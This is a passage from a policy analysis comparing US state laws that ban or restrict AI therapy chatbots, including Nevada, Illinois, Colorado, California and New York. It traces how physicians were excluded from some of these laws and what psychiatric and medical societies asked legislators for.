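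Tom Clark of the Nevada Association of School Boards supported the bill but suggested allowing an AI system once a federal agency or national association had recommended it as safe. Such an exception could have linked Nevada's ban to the FDA review that most psychiatrists in the APA's later survey wanted. The enacted law does not include one.

In *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticised the hearings as one-sided. It argued that the testimony did not reflect the real debate among researchers, and cited the Dartmouth trial of Therabot, published in *NEJM AI*. According to the foundation's summary, participants reported a closeness to the chatbot comparable to that with human therapists.

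The minutes of 7 May support the complaint about testimony. Every witness backed the bill, and nobody mentioned the Dartmouth trial or any other trial of a therapy chatbot. But the minutes don't show that the committee turned anyone away, so the imbalance may only reflect who chose to testify.

The trial is weaker evidence against the ban than Reason's summary suggests. It compared Therabot only with a waitlist, so it did not directly test the chatbot's similarity to human therapists. Therabot was also closely supervised, whereas NASW's complaint was about apps with no human involved. The trial would have better supported Taylor's point, since AB 406 makes no exception for chatbots like Therabot.

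### How Illinois excluded physicians

Illinois legislators also appealed to public fears of impostors. In the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez compared people seeking mental health care with a patient with stomach pain who consults a fake doctor or a chatbot imitating a doctor. By then, the bill's rules for clinicians no longer applied to doctors.

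The Illinois restrictions originally covered physicians, including psychiatrists. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), as Representative Bob Morgan introduced it in January 2025, listed "a licensed physician" among twelve kinds of licensed professional. It already barred these professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, but it did not yet require clients' consent to the use of AI on recorded sessions.

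Morgan then filed two amendments a week apart, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 1806* (2025) summarises:

- The amendment of 28 February defined consent, added rules on permitted uses of AI, barred professionals from using AI to detect emotions, and took behavior analysts off the list.
- The amendment of 7 March took physicians off the list. It also separated administrative from supplementary support, and required consent only when a professional used AI for supplementary support on a recorded or transcribed session.

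The House Health Care Licenses Committee adopted both by voice vote on 12 March and approved the bill 14–0. The House passed it 105–0 and the Senate 56–0. The House then accepted the Senate's changes 112–0, with one member voting present.

The final text adds "except for a physician" to the last entry in the list, which covers any other professional whom the state authorizes to provide therapy. Without that exception, the entry would have included doctors even with "physician" deleted from the list. The exclusion was plainly deliberate, but the official summary gives no reason for it and does not identify anyone who asked for it.

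That November, Davis Chambers, a psychiatry resident, argued in *Illinois' new AI therapy ban has a loophole* (2025) that the exclusion had little to do with chatbots and concerned ambient scribes, the software that drafts notes. Chambers wrote that the state medical society appeared to have objected to including physicians, but gave no source.

The order of the amendments fits this account. Physicians were on the list while the bill had no rule on recorded sessions. Morgan proposed such a rule, and a week later he proposed an amendment to ease it and take physicians off the list. But the February amendment added other restrictions that physicians might have disliked, including the ban on detecting emotions, and Morgan may have had his own reasons.

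It is unknown whether the medical society objected to HB 1806, or whether the Illinois Psychiatric Society, the APA's district branch, took a position on it. People use witness slips to tell an Illinois committee whether they support or oppose a bill, but a search found none for HB 1806 and did not cover the floor debates.

Chambers disagreed with the exclusion, arguing that doctors as well as therapists should have to tell patients who or what is listening, because a scribe can invent details and a busy doctor may miss them. The recording, the transcript and the signed note may also differ, which could matter in a malpractice case. This is one trainee's opinion, but it shows that not everyone in psychiatry welcomed the exclusion.

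### Whether psychiatrists in Illinois may still offer therapy

Chambers took the exclusion to mean that the Act's limits on AI do not apply to psychiatrists. The wording supports this, because both the consent rule and the list of forbidden uses in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* apply to a "licensed professional", a term that does not cover physicians.

Read literally, however, the same definition would make it illegal for a psychiatrist to treat depression, with or without AI, because Section 20(a) forbids any individual to provide therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy so broadly that the prohibition would even cover prescribing an antidepressant.

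The legislature is very unlikely to have intended to outlaw psychiatry, since the bill passed without a vote against it. The Act's stated purpose is to ensure that "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals" deliver therapy, and psychiatrists fit that description. The exception for physicians would also be unnecessary if the state did not already authorize them to provide therapy. A court would therefore probably let psychiatrists continue to practise and treat them as exempt from the limits on AI. The drafting is still careless, and a short clause stating that the Act does not restrict physicians' practice would have removed the problem.

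It is less certain that a psychiatrist could market a therapy chatbot. The psychiatrist could point out that the ban on letting AI communicate with clients applies only to licensed professionals. But section 20(a) applies to everyone, and a chatbot that treats people by itself provides therapy that no licensed professional conducts. The law can let psychiatrists do their own work without letting them offer software that does it for them. On this view, a company would gain nothing by replacing its supervising psychologist with a psychiatrist.

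### A psychiatrist with an ambient scribe

Suppose a psychiatrist uses scribe software to record a visit with a patient who has panic disorder. The software drafts a note and proposes a billing code. It also has two optional features, one that suggests treatment changes and one that estimates the patient's mood from their voice.

Nevada's AB 406 explicitly covers psychiatrists. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether they may use AI scribes, but the bill's main promoter understood it to allow them. Hillman told senators that many clinicians used AI for their therapy notes and that the bill would let them continue if they reviewed the results. NASW-NV later gave its members the same advice. A court need not follow a lobbying group's interpretation, but Hillman gave his before the Senate voted, which makes it somewhat more persuasive.

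The psychiatrist would therefore probably be safe using the scribe after checking the note and the billing code. The law doesn't require the patient's consent, though NASW-NV strongly recommends asking for it. The optional features are riskier because they bear on the care itself. NASW-NV also wrote that clinicians may use AI tools to "assist" with therapy, assessment and diagnosis as long as they don't delegate the work, but this is hard to reconcile with a ban on using AI "in connection with" direct care. A psychiatrist who relied on that advice could face discipline from the medical board.

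In Illinois, the Act probably lets the psychiatrist use the scribe and both optional features without the written notice and consent it requires of others, though other laws on recording and medical privacy still apply. A psychiatric nurse who sees the same patient must give written notice and get consent before using the scribe on a recorded session. The nurse may use the treatment suggestions only after reviewing and approving them, and may not use the mood feature. The patient may well not know why only the nurse asked for permission.

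Utah's HB 452 adds no duties for a psychiatrist who uses an AI scribe, because a scribe that only listens and writes is not a mental health chatbot. The search of legislative histories did not cover Utah's hearings, so it is unknown whether psychiatrists there helped keep clinicians' own tools out of the law.

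## Later state bills and how the laws compare with what psychiatrists asked for

Five more states passed laws in 2026 that news outlets describe as bans on AI therapy, and others set rules for chatbots in general. APA district branches in Maryland and Oregon sent their legislatures written positions on some of the later bills.

Bills on this subject used to be rare. Most of the 143 relevant bills that Shumate and colleagues found up to May 2025 did not mention mental health. Of those that didn't, 79 would foreseeably affect it, and 36 were so broad that any effect was uncertain. A hundred of the 143 bills carried civil penalties, but only 16 dealt with malpractice or liability, an issue the APA later raised with the FDA. Six restricted AI systems from impersonating clinicians, and eight required a plan for responding to suicidal users or threats. Twelve states, including Tennessee, had no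 relevant bill. By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 bills specifically on chatbots, in 37 states.

The three 2025 laws seem to have changed little. In *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, Moen (2026) lists the same main rules and maximum penalties as the enacted versions, having checked each statute on an official site in October on behalf of the wellness app Veisund.

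### Bans on the Illinois pattern

Ruder lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont along with Nevada and Illinois, but other lists differ. Moen's page leaves out Colorado and Maine because it covers only laws that Moen could read in an official text. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) included Idaho in April.

Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont follow Illinois most closely. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Maine's LD 2082 forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional delivers it. Moen found that Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois Act almost word for word, including the requirement for written consent before a clinician uses AI on a recorded session. Rhode Island's law took effect on 22 June 2026. The Rhode Island Legislature's *Legislation enacted to provide safety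 guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) announced it together with a second law, on chatbots and suicidal ideation.

Vermont's law, also from June, exempts services that are part of research approved by a review board, DHInsights reported. A supervised trial like Therabot's could presumably go ahead there, but the results would not allow the company to sell the chatbot afterwards.

Pennsylvania has considered at least two bills on AI in therapy, HB 1993 and HB 2100, but neither Ruder nor Moen lists a Pennsylvania law on the subject. The Pennsylvania Counseling Association supported HB 2100 in February 2026, in *Written Testimony of Dr. Madeleine M. Stevens, In Support of HB 2100* (Stevens, 2026).

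On 18 March 2026, a Minnesota House committee approved limits on clinicians' use of AI, according to Report for Minnesota's *Lawmakers move to limit the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Minnesota was not on Ruder's list in November. A pending New York bill, the Oversight of Technology in Mental Health Care Act, would impose fines of up to $50,000 per violation. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) notes that the bill would exclude physicians, as the Illinois Act does.

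### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), in force since August, has one set of rules for clinicians and another for everyone else. Becker's Behavioral Health describes the law as a prohibition on AI therapy chatbots, but the text is narrower than that.

In Colorado, clinicians may let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client only if clinician, client and system are all interacting in real time, so reading the conversation afterwards isn't enough. Illinois forbids such communication even with the therapist in the room. Unlike Illinois, Colorado also doesn't ban software that detects emotions. Colorado clinicians must get written consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session, and they may not turn away a client who refuses.

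Colorado prohibits companies from implying, in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs, that the system provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services, or that users' data have protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality. Unlike Nevada, it does not ban programming a system to provide care. If the company with the "AI therapist" for anxiety renamed it a "self-care companion" and removed every prohibited claim, the product would have a better chance of staying on sale in Colorado than in Nevada or Illinois.

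Two more provisions relate to the APA's requests to the FDA. Colorado exempts some products that the FDA has authorized to deliver behavioral health interventions, or has chosen not to regulate, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so a chatbot that the FDA cleared to treat depression would not qualify. Under the other provision, the company rules do not make clinicians liable for defects attributable to a system's developer or deployer. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the APA's request to shift liability to developers, but it leaves open whether a patient could sue the clinician under ordinary malpractice law.

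The Act seems to cover psychiatrists, because its limits apply to anyone "lawfully permitted to provide psychotherapy services" as well as to psychologists, counselors and social workers. But its disciplinary clause applies only to people licensed, registered or certified under the state's mental health professions law, so it is unclear what would happen to a psychiatrist who broke the rules.

According to the Colorado General Assembly, the state's psychological and counseling associations and its NASW chapter supported the bill at a Senate hearing. The Colorado Behavioral Healthcare Council wanted amendments. Whether Colorado's psychiatric society took a position is unknown.

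### California's vetoed bill

The largest of these bills, California's SB 903, would have limited anyone providing psychotherapy to administrative and supplementary uses of AI and stopped companies from advertising psychotherapy through companion chatbots (CalMatters, *SB 903*, 2026). The Assembly passed it 74–1 and the Senate 40–0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). A search did not find his reasons for the veto.

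Physicians' organisations left a clearer record in California than in Nevada or Illinois. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis for a 1 July hearing, lists the California Medical Association as opposed unless the bill was amended. The association and the state's hospitals argued that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI, and that the bill would restrict software that directs patients to the right care. The complaint about software had some force, because the bill then barred AI from assessing how urgently someone needed treatment. The bill's author agreed to allow such assessments if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. The licensing argument is harder to accept as a complete answer. Licensing law clearly stops an unlicensed person from practising, but it is less clear whether a company practises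 by running a chatbot, which is the kind of question raised in Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI.

No psychiatric society appears in the committee's lists of supporters and opponents, or in the earlier lists in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 903* (2026). Associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists co-sponsored the bill.

The committee's analysis does cite the APA's member survey on clinical note-taking. A few lines later, it attributes to "the APA" a 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that pose as therapists. The American Psychological Association wrote that letter, but only a footnote makes this clear. A legislator reading quickly could have concluded that psychiatrists had asked federal regulators to act against chatbots.

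SB 903 also shows how hard it is to write FDA review into a state ban. By June the bill let AI communicate therapeutically with patients if the FDA had approved the tool for that use. But a blanket exemption for any tool the FDA had cleared made that exception pointless. The July amendments removed the blanket exemption.

### Laws against posing as a clinician

Other states restrict how companies describe chatbots but don't require that humans provide therapy. Tennessee's law, in force since July 2026, bars anyone from advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. Moen describes it as a single sentence on advertising. The law doesn't prohibit AI therapy itself, so Ruder overstates its scope by treating it as a ban. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and consumers can sue.

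Nebraska's LB 525, enacted in April 2026, is similar. Hooper Lundy reported that it requires a conversational AI service to disclose that it is AI and prohibits it from representing itself as designed to provide professional mental health care.

California's AB 489, from 2025, covers all of health care. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, a company that develops or deploys an AI system may not state or imply that a licensed professional is providing its output. The rule applies to both advertising and what the chatbot tells users. It would prohibit a chatbot from calling itself a psychiatrist, but a company could still offer the same conversations if it accurately described them as AI.

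### Crisis and disclosure rules for chatbots in general

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, covers chatbots that the therapy bans mostly miss. According to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, nobody may operate an AI companion in the state without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Penalties reach $15,000 a day.

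To meet the definition of an AI companion, a system must remember earlier sessions to personalise the relationship, ask emotional questions that go beyond responding to the user, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition doesn't depend on how a chatbot is marketed, so a general-purpose chatbot that remembers earlier sessions could be covered. Its maker might argue that it rarely asks emotional questions unprompted.

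California's SB 243 (2025) also requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind users they know are minors to take a break. Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Moen counted twelve companion chatbot laws in eleven states by October 2026.

California and New York then passed laws to protect children who use chatbots. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits and lets an injured child, or a parent acting for the child, sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). New York will require chatbot providers to check users' ages from 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Providers may not offer minors chatbots with any of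 12 kinds of unsafe feature, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm.

### What psychiatric societies told legislatures

The Maryland and Washington psychiatric societies, the APA's two district branches covering Maryland, testify together as MPS/WPS. They supported one bill and opposed another. The bill they supported, HB 883, is a consumer protection bill on AI in behavioral health care. They asked for two minor changes to its definition of a behavioral health care provider. The list they submitted includes "a psychiatrist or other licensed physician" and ends with nurse practitioners, evidently one of the additions. Illinois legislators removed physicians from their list. But the two lists may serve different purposes, since Maryland's is part of a consumer protection bill and Illinois's determines which clinicians must limit their use of AI.

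MPS/WPS opposed HB 995, a 2026 bill on how behavioral health providers use AI, even though they supported "strategies to eliminate" AI as a substitute for clinicians. They may prefer regulating products to regulating practice, or they may have objected only to how HB 995 was drafted. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists the health system Kaiser Permanente and the state's psychology board as unfavourable to the bill, and several advocacy groups as favourable. Neither Ruder nor Moen lists Maryland among the states with AI therapy laws.

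The Oregon Psychiatric Physicians Association, another district branch, supported a bill to protect young people who use chatbots. Penumetcha, in *SB 1526, Chatbots and Youth Mental Health*, praised the bill's notice that an AI companion is artificial and its protocols for detecting suicidal users. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis, *SB 243*, lists the California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, which is not an APA branch, as a supporter of that bill.

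These documents somewhat weaken the complaint by Shumate and colleagues that clinicians rarely comment publicly on specific bills, but none endorses a ban like the one in Illinois.

### Two other medical bodies

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians of all specialties, wrote to three congressional caucuses in April 2026. Its most important request, summarised in the AMA's *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, was for Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions "without appropriate regulatory review". Unlike the Illinois ban, this one would let a company offer its chatbot if it passed review.

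The AMA also wanted crisis detection, reports of adverse events, strict limits on data collection, and a prohibition on chatbots presenting themselves as licensed clinicians. Several of these requests match state laws already in force, including Utah's limits on advertising and New York's crisis protocol. However, the AMA addressed its requests to Congress and took no position on state bans in its announcement.

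The council of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, a separate society from the AMA and the APA, approved the academy's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) in June. The statement is mainly about AI within clinical care and doesn't mention therapy chatbots. It calls for state and federal rules on oversight and audits to keep automated systems from withholding needed care or overriding clinicians' judgment. It also recommends that physicians tell patients and families when they use AI in care, which the Illinois Act does not require of them.

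### The case for a federal framework

Aldhalimi, of Yale's medical school, compared the laws of Illinois, Utah, Nevada and New York and found two basic approaches. Illinois regulates clinicians, who can be punished for misusing AI, but their patients can still use an unregulated chatbot at home. Utah regulates the product but leaves much of its clinical quality to the developer. Nevada and New York combine the two approaches.

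The differences also cause practical problems for clinicians. Hospitals often choose record systems with AI already built in, so therapists may be responsible for software they didn't choose. Psychologists increasingly treat patients across state lines under a compact that 46 jurisdictions have enacted, and must then follow different rules for the same software.

Aldhalimi proposes a federal minimum based on risk, covering consumer protection, medical devices and health data. States would keep control of professional licensing and could add protections. A federal minimum would help people in states with no law, but letting states go beyond it would leave much of the variation in place. Aldhalimi draws a comparison with the federal law on equal insurance coverage for mental health. Federal and state regulators shared enforcement of that law, but patients' access to care still varied widely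 between states.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal priorities, but it set no national safety standards in their place. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court. Aldhalimi wrote that the order had set the stage for a lawsuit against Colorado's first general AI law, which the state then replaced with a weaker one.

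That was not the therapy law. Colorado enacted HB 26-1195 six months after the order, and four other states passed the laws on Ruder's list the same year. In October, Moen still listed all three 2025 statutes as in force. The order has had no visible effect on these laws, though it may have discouraged legislators from introducing other bills. Aldhalimi thought Utah, Nevada and New York could be next, particularly because of their safety requirements. Laws based on licensing may be safer, since Aldhalimi considers licensing a state power.

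### Four measures that APA members support

The state laws provide unevenly for the four measures that most respondents to the APA's 2026 survey favoured.

| Law | Evidence-based standards | Privacy | Age restrictions | FDA clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Safety testing, but only to earn the affirmative defense | Limits on selling and sharing users' data | None | Not required |
| Nevada AB 406 | None | None for chatbot users | None | No exception for cleared products |
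| Illinois HB 1806 | None | Consent to AI on recorded sessions | None | No exception for cleared products |
| Colorado HB 26-1195 | None | Consent to recording; no misleading claims of confidentiality | None | Narrow exemption |
| New York's 2025 and 2026 laws | None | Deletion of age-check data | Age checks and limits for minors from 2027 | Not required |
| California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Child-safety audits | Not addressed in SB 243 | Extra protections for minors | Not required |

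The bans score poorly partly because a state that forbids a product has little reason to specify how well its maker must test it. Someone who wants no AI therapy at all could regard Illinois's ban as stricter than anything in the survey. A psychiatrist who wants proven products on the market would get more from Utah's law, which at least has a written testing standard.

Under federal law, only the FDA can grant clearance to a therapy chatbot, but a state legislature could make clearance a condition of sale or exempt cleared products from a ban. Until the FDA authorizes a therapy chatbot, either rule would keep all of them off the market. The state would also have to decide whether to ban "wellness" chatbots that fall outside FDA review.
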